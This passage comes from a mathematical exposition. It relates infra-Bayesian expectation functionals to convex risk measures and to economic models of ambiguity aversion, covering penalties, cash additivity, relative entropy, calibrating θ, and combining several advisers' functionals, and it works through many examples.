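| (0.01, 1) | 0.1 | (5, 0.05) | 5.05 |
| (0.0001, 1) | 0.01 | (50, 0.005) | 50.005 |

The scale λ has no upper limit, so the functional has no finite extension to losses. Under a pair with b = 0, a sure payoff of −0.1 has the value −0.1λ, which falls without bound as λ increases.

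Capping the scale solves this problem. Suppose we keep only the pairs with λ₁λ₂ ≥ 1/4 and λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 1.25, so that each mass lies between 1/4 and 1. The functional is then finite for every payoff and meets all the conditions of Appel and Kosoy's later definition. It is still not cash additive, because adding 0.5 to the payoff (0, 0.5) raises its value from 0.125 to 0.707, an increase of more than 0.5. It values every sure gain correctly but values a sure loss of 1 at −1.25, so testing it only on sure gains would misclassify it.

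If payoffs have to stay between 0 and 1, the user needs to check that h(f + c) = h(f) + c for uncertain payoffs as well, whenever f and f + c are both within range. With finitely many states, this is easy to check wherever h is differentiable, because the partial derivatives are the masses of the worst-case measure and so must add up to 1. For the geometric mean, they add up to 1 only when f₁ = f₂.

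### Functionals known on only some payoffs

*Niveloids* (Dolecki and Greco, 1995) studies niveloids, which are functionals that are monotone and cash additive but need not be concave. Value at Risk with its sign reversed is a niveloid, and so is every concave cash-additive functional. *2-coherent and 2-convex Conditional Lower Previsions* (2016) compares niveloids with capacities, which assign each event a number between 0 and 1 and never assign a smaller number to a larger event. A niveloid with h(0) = 0 extends these minimal requirements from events to payoffs.

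A supervisor's list of acceptable positions also defines a niveloid if it includes every position that is at least as good in every state as a listed one, and if there is a limit to the size of the sure losses on it. According to *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020), every niveloid on bounded payoffs arises in this way from the list of positions to which it assigns a value of at least zero.

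Monotonicity and cash additivity together are equivalent to a single inequality:

h(f) − h(f′) ≤ sup(f − f′),

where the supremum is over the states. To derive it, call the supremum d. Then f ≤ f′ + d, so h(f) ≤ h(f′ + d) = h(f′) + d. Conversely, if f ≤ f′, the supremum is at most zero, and the inequality gives h(f) ≤ h(f′). Comparing f + c with f in both orders gives cash additivity.

Unlike cash additivity, this inequality is useful when h is known for only a few payoffs, since those payoffs may include f but not f + c. *Niveloids and their extensions* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2014) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for extending h from the known payoffs to a niveloid on the whole space, and for making the extension concave or convex. In finance, the question is whether the part of a regulator's policy that outsiders know is consistent with a monetary risk measure.

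For bounded payoffs, the conditions are easy to derive. A niveloid extension exists if the inequality holds for every two known payoffs. One such extension gives any other payoff f the largest value of h(f′) + inf(f − f′) over the known payoffs f′. For a concave extension, the known values must also pass the test when we replace f by a mixture of known payoffs:

Σ wᵢh(fᵢ) − h(f′) ≤ sup(Σ wᵢfᵢ − f′),

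for all nonnegative weights wᵢ that add up to 1.

Suppose a regulator lets a bank withdraw 6 against a position that pays 10 in a boom and nothing in a recession, 6 against the reverse position, and nothing against an empty account. Each pair of these decisions satisfies the first inequality, and all three fit the niveloid equal to 0.6 times the higher payoff plus 0.4 times the lower. But half of each position combined pays 5 in either state. Concavity would require the regulator to allow a withdrawal of at least 6 against this combination, while cash additivity allows only 5. The decisions are therefore inconsistent with every convex risk measure.

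The same inequality shows that the test for payoffs between 0 and 1 is sufficient. Suppose h(f + c) = h(f) + c whenever both payoffs are within range, and let d be the largest value of f − f′. If d is positive, let k = max(f − d, 0). Then k is at most f′, while k + d is at least f and still within range. Therefore

h(f) ≤ h(k + d) = h(k) + d ≤ h(f′) + d.

If d ≤ 0, then f + |d| ≤ f′, and the inequality follows. Mixtures of payoffs between 0 and 1 stay in that range, so the concavity of h there gives the condition for a concave extension. A functional that passes the test therefore agrees, up to sign, with a convex risk measure on all bounded payoffs.

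There may be several such risk measures. In *The Structure of Variational Preferences*, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that the penalties representing a variational preference include a smallest and a largest, and that every convex, lower semicontinuous penalty between them represents the same preference. If utility is unbounded, the two are equal. In the penalised urn with payoffs between 0 and 1, the worst-case share of black balls always lies between 1/6 and 1/2, so the penalty on an urn without black balls can be anything from 1/4 to infinity without changing any choice.

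### Classes of functional

The functional's class depends on the scale λ of each measure with a finite penalty and on the smallest constant b paired with that measure. The functional is cash-additive if every such measure has λ = 1, and crisp if every such measure also has b = 0. Several other classes relax or replace these constraints.

One of them comes from an objection to cash additivity. Banks set capital aside today, but their positions pay out later. El Karoui and Ravanelli (2007), in *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity*, point out that cash additivity expresses both amounts in the same unit, as if discounting a future payment involved no risk of its own. When interest rates are uncertain, or a counterparty may default, an extra dollar later may be worth less than a dollar of capital now. They therefore ask only that, for c ≥ 0,

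ρ(f + c) ≥ ρ(f) − c.

A monotone, convex ρ with this property is a cash-subadditive risk measure. Its dual representation uses measures with λ ≤ 1.

The constraint b = 0 has a counterpart in economics. Fabbri, Principi and Stanca (2024), in *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes*, compare variational preferences with the confidence preferences that Chateauneuf and Faro introduced in 2009. Here the decision maker assigns each distribution p a confidence level d(p) and ranks acts by

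min over p of E_p[u(f)] / d(p),

where u gives the worst consequence a utility of 0. Dividing by d(p) has the same effect as using the measure p/d(p), which has λ = 1/d(p) and b = 0. A variational preference adds a constant for an implausible distribution, whereas a confidence preference multiplies its expected utility. The geometric mean is of this kind. If p is the probability of one of the two states, its confidence function is d(p) = 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 when either state is certain.

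Appel and Kosoy also single out the constraint λ + b = 1, which they call cohomogenous. A homogenous functional is linear along every ray from a payoff of 0, while a cohomogenous one is linear along every ray from a sure payoff of 1.

| Constraint | Property of h, for a ≥ 0 and real c | Infra-Bayesianism | Mathematical finance | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 and b = 0 | h(af + c) = ah(f) + c | crisp | coherent | maxmin expected utility |
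| λ = 1 | h(f + c) = h(f) + c | C-additive | convex | variational |
| λ ≤ 1 | h(f + c) ≤ h(f) + c if c ≥ 0 | 1-Lipschitz | cash subadditive | constant subadditive |
| b = 0 | h(af) = ah(f) | homogenous | positively homogeneous | confidence preference, for payoffs of at least 0 |
| λ + b = 1 | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + ah(1 + f) | cohomogenous | no separate name | no separate name |
| None | monotone and concave | infradistribution | no separate name | compare uncertainty-averse preferences |

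To prove the entry for λ ≤ 1, first suppose that every measure has a mass of at most 1. Adding c ≥ 0 to a payoff then adds λc ≤ c to its value under each pair, so h(f + c) ≤ h(f) + c. Conversely, suppose this inequality holds. Setting f = −c gives 0 = h(0) ≤ h(−c) + c, so h(−c) ≥ −c. Under any pair, the constant payoff −c has the value −λc + b, which is at least h(−c). Therefore (λ − 1)c ≤ b for every c ≥ 0, which requires λ ≤ 1.

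An infradistribution is crisp if it has any two of the properties homogenous (b = 0), C-additive (λ = 1) and cohomogenous (λ + b = 1). The first two together are the definition of crisp, and the third combined with either of them implies the other. An infradistribution with b = 0 and λ ≤ 1 is also crisp, because h(1) = 1 requires λ + b ≥ 1 for every pair, so λ = 1.

Some of the names in the table mean different things in different papers. El Karoui and Ravanelli call a measure normalised if ρ(0) = 0, whereas an infradistribution also needs h(1) = 1. For example, with a known discount factor of 0.95, h(f) = 0.95 E[f] is the negative of a cash-subadditive risk measure, but h(1) = 0.95. El Karoui and Ravanelli also call a cash-subadditive measure coherent if it is positively homogeneous, even though λ can be less than 1. Their example measures a firm's insolvency risk by the price of an option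 that pays the firm's losses. Ignoring discounting, this gives h(f) = −E[max(−f, 0)]. Every sure gain then has value 0, so no rescaling can turn h into an infradistribution.

Economists classify rankings, and functionals from different rows can produce the same ranking. For example, let h(f) = E_P[f] when E_P[f] ≥ 0 and h(f) = 2E_P[f] when E_P[f] < 0. This infradistribution has scales from 1 to 2, yet it ranks payoffs as expected utility does. To classify the ranking, one converts h(f) into a certainty equivalent, the sure payoff c with h(c) = h(f), and then tests whether the certainty equivalent is cash additive.

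The last row of the table makes a similar comparison with uncertainty-averse preferences, which Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Montrucchio characterised in 2011. These preferences keep the axiom that mixing two equally good acts does no harm but drop weak C-independence. The value of a payoff f is the lowest value of G(E_p[f], p) over p, where G increases with the expected payoff and can depend on p in many ways. For a variational preference, G is E_p[f] + c(p), and for a confidence preference it is E_p[f]/d(p). The ranking produced by an infradistribution belongs to this class if h is strictly increasing on sure payoffs. The converse fails because an uncertainty-averse preference need not have a concave representation.

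### Cash additivity as a description of people

Experiments suggest that cash additivity describes only some people. Fabbri and colleagues cite Baillon and Placido (2019), who found that about 40 percent of subjects were equally averse to ambiguity at every level of welfare, as variational preferences require. Another 40 percent or so became less averse as their welfare improved. Fabbri and colleagues conclude that a model with constant aversion would predict most subjects' choices poorly unless one accepts errors of up to 10 percent.

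If h is its own certainty equivalent, the second pattern means that h(f + c) ≥ h(f) + c for c ≥ 0. The geometric mean behaves this way, but only because its payoffs cannot be negative. If utility has no upper or lower limit, a concave functional that passes the test on sure payoffs, valuing every sure gain and loss correctly, is cash additive. The inequality then cannot be strict, and the aversion to ambiguity that the functional represents cannot fall as welfare improves. A modeller who wants falling aversion therefore has to limit the utility scale or give up concavity. Fabbri and colleagues do not assume concavity. In one of their formulas, each act has its own set of penalty functions, with larger sets for better acts, and the decision maker uses the function that gives the highest value.

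Almost half of the subjects also became more tolerant of ambiguity when the whole uncertain payoff was scaled up from the worst outcome. Concavity and h(0) = 0 imply h(af) ≥ ah(f) for a between 0 and 1, so halving a payoff never reduces its value by more than half. An infradistribution that values sure payoffs correctly therefore cannot reproduce the subjects' behaviour if their tolerance strictly increased with the stake.

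### An extra state for the missing mass

A measure with total mass 0.95 is an ordinary probability distribution with one state left out. El Karoui and Ravanelli restore that state to turn a cash-subadditive risk measure into a cash-additive one. If x is the payoff in the extra state, define

ĥ(f, x) = h(f − x) + x.

Adding c in every state, including the extra one, leaves f − x unchanged and raises the value by c, so ĥ is cash additive. It is also concave. It remains to check that raising x never lowers the value. Raising it by c lowers the first term by at most c, because λ ≤ 1, and raises the second by exactly c. Hence ĥ is monotone and −ĥ is a convex risk measure. Under a pair (m, b), the value of (f, x) is

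m(f) + (1 − λ)x + b.

The extra state now has probability 1 − λ, and the penalty is unchanged. Setting x = 0 recovers h.

For example, let a position pay 10 or −4 with equal probability, and suppose the discount factor lies between 0.9 and 1. In the worst case it is 0.9 for the gain and 1 for the loss, so the value is (9 − 4)/2 = 2.5. The corresponding measure is (0.45, 0.5), which leaves a probability of 0.05 for the extra state. If the position pays 1 more in both original states, its value rises by only 0.95. If it also pays 1 in the extra state, its value rises by 1.

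El Karoui and Ravanelli interpret the extra state as a default. When x = 0, the holder receives nothing if the counterparty fails before the payment is due. The missing mass can instead represent an uncertain discount factor, because multiplying a probability distribution by a factor between 0 and 1 in each state gives a measure with total mass at most 1.

Appel and Kosoy interpret the missing mass as the probability that the situation being evaluated never arises. When an observation rules out some states, the measure that remains usually has λ below 1. The extra state stands for a branch that did not happen, and b accounts for the payoff there. In the cohomogenous case, b = 1 − λ, so the value under a pair is m(f) + (1 − λ) × 1, as if the extra state always had a payoff of 1.

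For an infradistribution with λ ≤ 1, the payoff in the extra state can be set to either 0 or 1. The penalty is b if the state pays 0 and λ + b − 1 if it pays 1. For a pair with λ = 0.8 and b = 0.3, the extra state has probability 0.2, and the penalties are 0.3 and 0.1. Both choices add 0.3 to m(f), since a payoff of 1 contributes 0.2 in expectation on top of the penalty of 0.1. The lowest penalty is zero under the first choice because h(0) = 0, and under the second because h(1) = 1. If a cash-subadditive risk measure has h(1) < 1, setting the payoff to 1 would require a negative penalty.

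When λ exceeds 1, the extra state would need a negative probability, but a change of units avoids this. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of h. Dividing h by L reduces every mass to at most 1 without changing how h ranks payoffs. The construction then gives

ĥ(f, x) = h(f − x)/L + x, so h(f) = Lĥ(f, 0).

Every infradistribution on bounded continuous payoffs therefore equals L times the negative of a convex risk measure. This risk measure is defined on a space with one extra state and is restricted to positions that pay nothing in that state. For the capped geometric mean, L is 1.25. Dividing the measure (0.5, 0.5) by L gives (0.4, 0.4), and the extra state gets the remaining probability of 0.2. The construction does not apply to the uncapped geometric mean, which has no finite L.

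One can apply theorems about convex risk measures to ĥ and translate the results back to h. This does not make h itself cash additive, which matters in models with several stages because each stage must pass sure payoffs back to the previous one unchanged.

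## Choosing the penalty and saying what it means

A functional's class doesn't determine which penalty to use. We can compare the usual choices with a coin of unknown bias. Let f pay 0 on heads and 1 on tails, let the reference distribution P give each side probability 1/2, and let p be the probability of tails under an alternative model. Anyone who trusted P completely would value f at 0.5.

| Penalty | Constant charged to p | Worst-case p | Value of f |
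|---|---|---|---|
| Hard set | 0 if p is between 0.3 and 0.7, otherwise infinite | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Relative entropy, θ = 1 | ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | 0.2689 | 0.3799 |
| Quadratic, θ = 1 | 2(p − 1/2)² | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Mean of the worst half | 0 if no event has more than twice its reference probability, otherwise infinite | 0 | 0 |

The last penalty gives the average payoff over the worst half of outcomes, known in finance as expected shortfall. With two equally likely outcomes, doubling the probability of the worse one makes it certain, so the value is the lower payoff.

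One bet hides most of the differences. They appear when the payoff on tails changes:

| Payoff on tails | Hard set | Relative entropy | Quadratic | Worst half | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.380 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.566 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 1.200 | 0.675 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.000 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0 | −7.500 |

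A hard set suits someone who can justify its boundary, for instance because a manufacturer guarantees a range for the coin's bias. Without such a reason, the boundary is awkward, since a model with p = 0.30 counts in full while one with p = 0.29 is ignored.

Relative entropy can generate a hard set too. The models between 0.3 and 0.7 are exactly those within 0.0823 of the fair coin in relative entropy. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, notes that Hansen and Sargent also introduced this version, under the name constraint preferences, and that applied work uses the penalty because it is easier to handle. The hard set and the penalty can agree on any single bet but not on all bets. For example, to make p = 0.3 the worst case, the entropic functional needs θ = 0.847 when tails pays 1 and θ = 0.424 when it pays 2.

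The entropic functional penalizes small bets lightly and large, improbable losses very heavily. Suppose a position loses 10 with probability 1 percent and otherwise breaks even. Its expected payoff is −0.1. The worst-half rule values it at −0.2, the quadratic penalty at −0.595 and relative entropy at −5.40. The entropic value is so low because the entropic worst case raises the probability of the loss from 1 percent to 99.6 percent. With θ = 1, this penalty is too severe for a user who is unsure whether the 1 percent might be 2 or 3 percent. The worst-half rule has the opposite weakness, since it never more than doubles a probability. Its value also doesn't depend on how good the better half of the outcomes is.

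Using any of these penalties except the hard set means assuming that P is right about which events are impossible. If P gives an event probability zero, any model that gives it a positive probability has an infinite penalty.

### Where mean–variance stops being monotone

For a general reference distribution, the quadratic penalty of q is (E_P[(dq/dP)²] − 1)/(2θ), where dq/dP is the density of q with respect to P. The penalised urn used this penalty with θ = 1, an even three-way split as the reference, and the added restriction that a third of the balls are red. For payoffs that do not vary too much, the resulting value is

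E_P[f] − (θ/2) Var_P[f],

which is the mean–variance criterion of portfolio theory. For more variable payoffs the two formulas separate, and the criterion stops being monotone. By its lights, a coin that pays 4 on tails is worth no more than a coin that pays nothing.

A small increase in the payoff in one state s raises the mean in proportion to P(s) and the variance term in proportion to θP(s)(f(s) − E_P[f]). The criterion therefore rises only if f(s) exceeds the mean by less than 1/θ. Beyond that point, it behaves as if state s had negative probability, which the penalised version forbids.

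Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2004), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, illustrate the failure with four equally likely states and θ = 2. Mean–variance gives the payoffs (1, 2, 3, 4) a value of 1.25 and the payoffs (1, 2, 3, 5) a value of 0.5625, although the second position is never worse. They show that the penalised functional is the smallest monotone functional that agrees with mean–variance wherever mean–variance is monotone. To compute it, one lowers the highest payoffs to a common cap so that none exceeds the mean of the capped payoffs by more than 1/θ, then applies the mean–variance formula. In the example the cap is 2.5, so both positions become (1, 2, 2.5, 2.5), with a value of 1.625.

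So the repair removes the perverse ranking but leaves the user indifferent between a best payoff of 4 and one of 5. It is still a real improvement when choosing a portfolio. Maccheroni and colleagues consider a safe asset that returns 1 and a risky one whose return in its best state, with probability 10 percent, is 1.05. With θ = 10, an investor following either rule puts 2.083 times their wealth into the risky asset, borrowing the difference. If the return in the best state rises to 1.10, the mean–variance holding falls to 1.357, and at a return of 3 it falls to 0.057. The holding under the monotone rule falls to 1.838 and stays there.

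### Which of two penalties is more cautious

Ann is at least as averse to ambiguity as Bob if, whenever she prefers an uncertain act to a sure payoff, he does too. Maccheroni and colleagues proved in 2006 that, for two people with the same utility function, this holds exactly when Ann's smallest penalty function is at or below Bob's at every distribution. A lower penalty adds less to the expected utility under an unfavourable distribution, so that distribution can bring the minimum down further.

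If Ann's penalties are at most Bob's at every p, then her value h(f) = min { E_p[f] + α(p) } is at most his for every payoff f. Conversely, α(p) is the largest value of h(f) − E_p[f] over all payoffs f, so if Ann's h is at most Bob's for every payoff, her α is at most his at every p.

For the coin, the quadratic penalty never exceeds relative entropy with the same θ, so the quadratic column of the table never exceeds the entropic one. The worst-half penalty is zero everywhere, so it is the most cautious of all. Whether the hard set or relative entropy is more robust depends on the stakes. The hard set gives the lower value until tails pays about 1.8, and relative entropy gives the lower value after that.

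The comparison concerns a person's attitude to uncertainty, which *The Structure of Variational Preferences* separates from how much uncertainty the person perceives. The paper starts from the rankings that stay the same when both acts are mixed with any third act, and interprets these as the ones the person is sure about. A unique closed convex set of distributions describes these rankings. The person is sure that one act is at least as good as another when its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. That set is the closure of the domain of the largest penalty that represents the preference.

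Two people can perceive the same uncertainty and still differ in caution. In the penalised urn with payoffs between 0 and 1, the perceived uncertainty is the range of worst-case shares of black balls, from 1/6 to 1/2. Someone who uses the plain worst case over the same range perceives the same uncertainty but values a bet on black at 1/6 instead of 1/4. When utility is unbounded, a single penalty describes both the perceived uncertainty, through its domain, and the attitude towards it, through its size. For an entropic decision maker facing finitely many states, the domain then includes every distribution on the states with positive probability under P, so changing θ changes only the attitude.

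### Axioms for relative entropy

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini suspected that relative entropy was a choice of convenience. They compared it to the Cobb–Douglas utility function, which economists use because it is easy to work with. Strzalecki's 2007 draft of *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* quotes their view that "there might not exist behaviorally significant axioms" for relative entropy.

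Strzalecki found that adding Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle to the axioms for variational preferences means the penalty must be a multiple of relative entropy from some reference distribution, with expected utility as the limiting case. The principle requires that if two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, those outcomes do not affect how the acts are ranked. The result holds if at least three disjoint events matter to the decision maker. The published version also assumes a continuity axiom, which makes the measures countably additive.

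The sure-thing principle implies that the person ranks acts by E_P[φ(u(f))] for some increasing function φ. Under cash additivity, adding a constant k to every payoff leaves the ranking unchanged, so φ(x + k) must equal a(k)φ(x) + b(k) for some numbers a(k) > 0 and b(k). The only increasing concave solutions, up to scale, are φ(x) = x and φ(x) = −exp(−θx). The first gives expected utility, and the second gives the entropic functional, whose dual penalty is relative entropy. Any penalty other than these two therefore violates the sure-thing principle for some acts.

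As a result, the entropic functional with all models allowed cannot reproduce the choices Ellsberg's subjects made with the three-colour urn. They reversed their choice when yellow began to pay in both bets, which the sure-thing principle forbids. If the states are the three colours and P gives each one probability 1/3, the functional with θ = 1 values a bet on red and a bet on black at 0.237 each. To reproduce the pattern, the user has to treat the share of red balls as known and allow only models with p(red) = 1/3. Red is then worth 0.333 and black 0.253, but the functional no longer satisfies the principle.

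Multiplier preferences do explain Ellsberg's other experiment, in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. The model treats the known urn as a lottery with objective odds and applies a penalty only to the unknown urn.

### Measuring θ

The same two urns allow an experimenter to measure θ. Strzalecki's procedure asks for the sure amount that a person finds as good as a $100 bet on the known urn, and for the corresponding amount on the unknown urn. The first answer reveals the curvature of u, and the gap between the two then determines θ. (His parameter multiplies relative entropy, so it is the reciprocal of the θ used here.)

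Suppose the answers are $50 and $40. The first is consistent with utility that is linear in money. The second requires

−(1/θ) ln((1 + exp(−100θ))/2) = 40,

which gives θ ≈ 0.0082 per dollar, or 0.000082 per cent.

Larger stakes provide a useful check on such an estimate before it is used. With this θ, a bet on the unknown urn that pays $1,000 or nothing is worth only about $84, and no prize can raise the value above $84.30. Few people who paid $40 for the smaller bet would value the larger one so low. If this person doesn't, either their utility is not linear over that range or the entropic form is wrong for them, and two answers are not enough to tell which.

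Bets on the known urn are needed to distinguish concern about ambiguity from risk aversion. Strzalecki's draft compares a person with utility −exp(−x) and no concern about ambiguity with a person with utility x and θ = 1. They make identical choices on bets with unknown odds. They differ only on bets with objective odds, where the first person is as cautious as before and the second is less cautious.

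Macroeconomists often have no such experiments and use what Anderson, Hansen and Sargent call detection error probabilities. They choose θ so that the available data could not easily distinguish the worst-case model from the reference. For the coin with θ = 1, the reference has p = 0.5 and the worst-case model has p = 0.2689. After 10 tosses, a likelihood test picks the wrong model about 22 percent of the time, so caution about the worst-case model seems reasonable. After 100 tosses, the error rate is below 1 percent, and a user who kept θ = 1 would be guarding against a model that the data had practically excluded. The worst-case model depends on the bet as well as on θ, so the calibration has to be repeated for each decision problem.

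### Three readings of the constant

In economics, the constant paired with a model expresses an attitude to ambiguity. Maccheroni and colleagues use u to represent attitudes to known risks and the penalty to represent attitudes to ambiguity. Two people with the same information may have different penalties without either being mistaken.

A financial regulator can also read a model's penalty as a tolerance, the largest expected loss that an acceptable position can have under that model. With relative entropy and θ = 1, the bet on the coin less a sure 0.3799 is barely acceptable. It gains 0.12 on average under the reference model and loses 0.111 on average under the worst-case model, which is the most the regulator tolerates under that model. The regulator chooses θ as a matter of policy and can defend the choice by pointing to the positions it makes acceptable.

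The infra-Bayesian constant can instead come from branches that did not occur. Suppose the agent gave its present situation a probability of 0.8 and would have received a payoff of 0.5 in the alternative. The alternative contributes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which is the constant paired with a measure of mass 0.8. (Updating on an observation involves a further rescaling.) If the alternative payoff had been 1, the constant would have been 0.2, even though the agent would have been no more or less cautious. This constant is a probability multiplied by a payoff, so a change in it need not reflect a change in the agent's attitude.

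### Can a constant be a belief?

An online exchange about infra-Bayesianism raised a difficulty for non-crisp hypotheses. One participant accepted that a concave expectation functional can express almost any kind of risk aversion. But a hypothesis is supposed to describe the world, and the functional that expresses an agent's caution may not describe its environment.

The participant's example was an infinite sequence of bits. A fair coin determines the even bits, and another agent chooses the odd ones. The observer cannot model that agent but suspects it slightly favours 1. A risk-averse observer might make a small bet on 1. An observer who wanted only to describe the situation might claim no knowledge of the odd bits and never bet on them. If we derive a set of measures from the small bet, we seem to have found a set that rationalises the behaviour. We should instead start with the facts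 and derive the behaviour from them.

The two observers do need different kinds of functional. With a crisp functional, the value of a bet at fixed odds is proportional to the stake, so if utility is linear in money, the best stake is either nothing or everything. But for an entropic observer with θ = 1 and a reference probability of 0.6 for 1, the best stake at even odds is 0.203, with a value of 0.0204. At that stake, the worst-case model is a fair coin, and the value of the bet equals the penalty on that model.

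The reply was that a non-crisp functional still makes a claim about the world, but a graded one. A crisp infradistribution promises that if the true distribution is in the set, expected utility will be at least h(f). It promises nothing otherwise. A non-crisp one makes a promise that varies with the true distribution. For a cash-additive functional, the promise is

E_p[f] ≥ h(f) − α(p).

If the odd bit is really fair, the entropic observer is promised an average payoff of at least 0.0204 − 0.0204 = 0, and the bet's average payoff is exactly 0. The set of models thus becomes a fuzzy set, where membership is a matter of degree, which is why the ordinary case is called "crisp". The degree of membership has a formal definition in three classes. In the cash-additive class it depends on the penalty. In the homogenous class it is a factor d(p), and E_p[f] is promised to be at least d(p)h(f). In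 the cohomogenous class a similar factor limits how far expected utility can fall short of 1.

This gives the constant a precise meaning, but it does not make it a description of the world. The inequality follows from the definition of α and holds for every p, whichever distribution is the true one. "The distribution is in C" can be false. "The distribution has a penalty of 0.0204" cannot be false in the same way, because it concerns the guarantee that the agent asks for under that distribution. A cash-additive functional excludes something only where its penalty is infinite, and the entropic observer's penalty is finite for every bias of the odd bit. (Whether data can reveal a penalty is a separate problem for the theory of learning.)

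The units support the same conclusion, because the constants scale with utility, while a degree of belief should not depend on how anyone measures utility. In the entropic case, the penalty is the product of relative entropy and 1/θ. Relative entropy has no unit and ranks models by their distance from the reference, and evidence can bear on that ranking. The factor 1/θ converts the distance into utility. It is reasonable to call the ranking a belief and the conversion rate an attitude, but the functional contains only their product, so it does not determine this division.

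A second reply in the exchange reversed the objection, arguing that by duality all risk aversion of this kind can be interpreted as radical uncertainty about some part of the environment, with the worst assumed about that part. This is mathematically correct, but it cannot settle what an agent believes. Strzalecki's two people make the same choices on bets with unknown odds, even though one of them trusts the reference distribution completely.

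Even a crisp set does not necessarily represent a person's beliefs. Siniscalchi (2005), in *A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors*, describes someone who values bets on the three-colour urn by their worst case when the share of green balls is between 1/6 and 1/2. The person would make the same choices by considering every share from 0 to 2/3 and weighting the worst case by 3/4 and the best case by 1/4. Choices therefore cannot show which range the person has in mind. Siniscalchi calls a distribution plausible if, on some collection of acts, the person behaves like an expected-utility maximiser with that distribution and no other. Both descriptions of the urn then yield the same two plausible distributions, with green at 1/6 and at 1/2. This approach does not extend to penalties in general, because it assumes independence for mixtures with constant acts, which preferences in the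 penalised urn example violate.

The last reply described the world with a collection of hypotheses instead of the single functional. One hypothesis can leave the odd bits completely open, while under another, 1 is more frequent among them. An agent that considers both would bet on the odd bits occasionally and stop if it kept losing. It would profit if the second hypothesis were true and lose little if the bits were unpredictable or chosen to make it lose. The agent makes this small bet because it is uncertain which hypothesis holds, and both hypotheses can be crisp.

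## Combining several functionals into one

An agent with several hypotheses has a functional for each, and a bank may have one from every trading desk. There are four standard ways to merge these functionals into one, each suited to a different situation. Suppose two advisers assess the same uncertain payoff with functionals h₁ and h₂, whose penalties are α₁ and α₂.

| Operation | Situation it fits | Penalty on a measure m | Entropic pair | Hard-set pair |
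|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Either adviser may be right | Closed convex hull of the smaller penalty | 0.3799 | 0.3 |
| Mixture | The user has a probability for each adviser | Cheapest way to split m between them | 0.3799 | 0.4 |
| Supremum | Both advisers are right | Larger penalty | 0.3799 | 0.5 |
| Risk-sharing convolution | Two parties divide the payoff | Sum of the penalties | 0.4381 | 0.5 |

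The last two columns give the value of a coin that pays 1 on tails and nothing on heads. In the entropic pair, both advisers use the entropic functional with θ = 1 and a fair coin as the reference. In the hard-set pair, the first adviser allows any probability of tails from 0.3 to 0.6, and the second allows any from 0.5 to 0.8. The mixture gives each adviser a weight of 1/2. For every payoff, the value never falls from one row to the next.

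The names vary between fields. Barrieu and El Karoui (2005), in *Inf-convolution of risk measures and optimal risk transfer*, credit Föllmer and Schied with the theorem that a supremum of convex risk measures is again a convex risk measure. Reversing the sign turns that supremum into the minimum in the table. Kosoy prefers to order infradistributions by the size of their sets, which also swaps the two names.

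### Either adviser may be right

Someone who doesn't know how likely each adviser is to be right can take the lower of the two values, min(h₁(f), h₂(f)). A position is then acceptable only if both advisers accept it. *A theory for combinations of risk measures* (Righi, 2018) describes this as the usual choice of an investor or regulator who seeks protection.

The worst case now uses the smaller of the two penalties at each measure, but this pointwise minimum need not be convex. Suppose one adviser is certain that the probability of tails is 0.4 and the other is certain that it is 0.6. The minimum is zero only at these two values, but the penalty recovered from the functional is zero everywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, as with the economist who allowed just two models. In general, the recovered penalty is the closed convex hull of the minimum, which is the largest convex and lower semicontinuous function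 that never exceeds the minimum.

The minimum of two infradistributions is always an infradistribution, but the minimum of infinitely many may not be. Suppose that, for each natural number, one adviser is certain that this number is the true state. The minimum of their functionals is the functional for total ignorance, which lacks compact almost-support. Appel and Kosoy exclude such cases by requiring a common bound on the Lipschitz constants and, for each ε, a single compact set that is an ε-almost-support for every adviser's functional.

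### A probability for each adviser

A user who thinks the first adviser is right with probability w can value f at wh₁(f) + (1 − w)h₂(f). The worst case can use a different measure for each adviser. With m₁ for the first and m₂ for the second, the value is

wm₁(f) + (1 − w)m₂(f) + wα₁(m₁) + (1 − w)α₂(m₂).

The first two terms add up to the integral of f under the mixed measure m = wm₁ + (1 − w)m₂, so the penalty on m is the lowest average penalty over all ways of writing m as such a mixture. Righi proves the formula for arbitrary collections of convex risk measures, under continuity and measurability conditions. For an infinite mixture of infradistributions, the weighted average of the Lipschitz constants must also be finite.

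In the hard-set pair, the lowest probability of tails under the mixture is 0.4, the average of 0.3 and 0.5. For identical entropic advisers, the mixture equals the functional they share, because relative entropy is convex and splitting therefore does not lower the penalty. Mixing the two advisers who are certain of 0.4 and 0.6 gives a fair coin with no uncertainty about its bias, whereas taking the minimum keeps the whole range from 0.4 to 0.6.

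A user may also be unsure of the weights. Righi covers this with a further penalty on the weights themselves. The mixture permits a single choice of weights, and the minimum permits every choice at no cost. If the first adviser's weight in the hard-set pair can be anything from 1/4 to 3/4, the bet on tails is worth 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.35. Infra-Bayesianism builds such a prior by composing two stages, the choice of a hypothesis and then of a state. (An observation changes the weights as well as the hypotheses.)

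### Both advisers are right

Suppose one adviser knows only that a third of the balls in the three-colour urn are red, and another knows only that a third are black. As far as either can tell, there may be no yellow balls, so both value a bet on yellow at 0. Someone who trusts both knows that a third of the balls are yellow and values the bet at 1/3, whereas any mixture of the advisers' values is 0.

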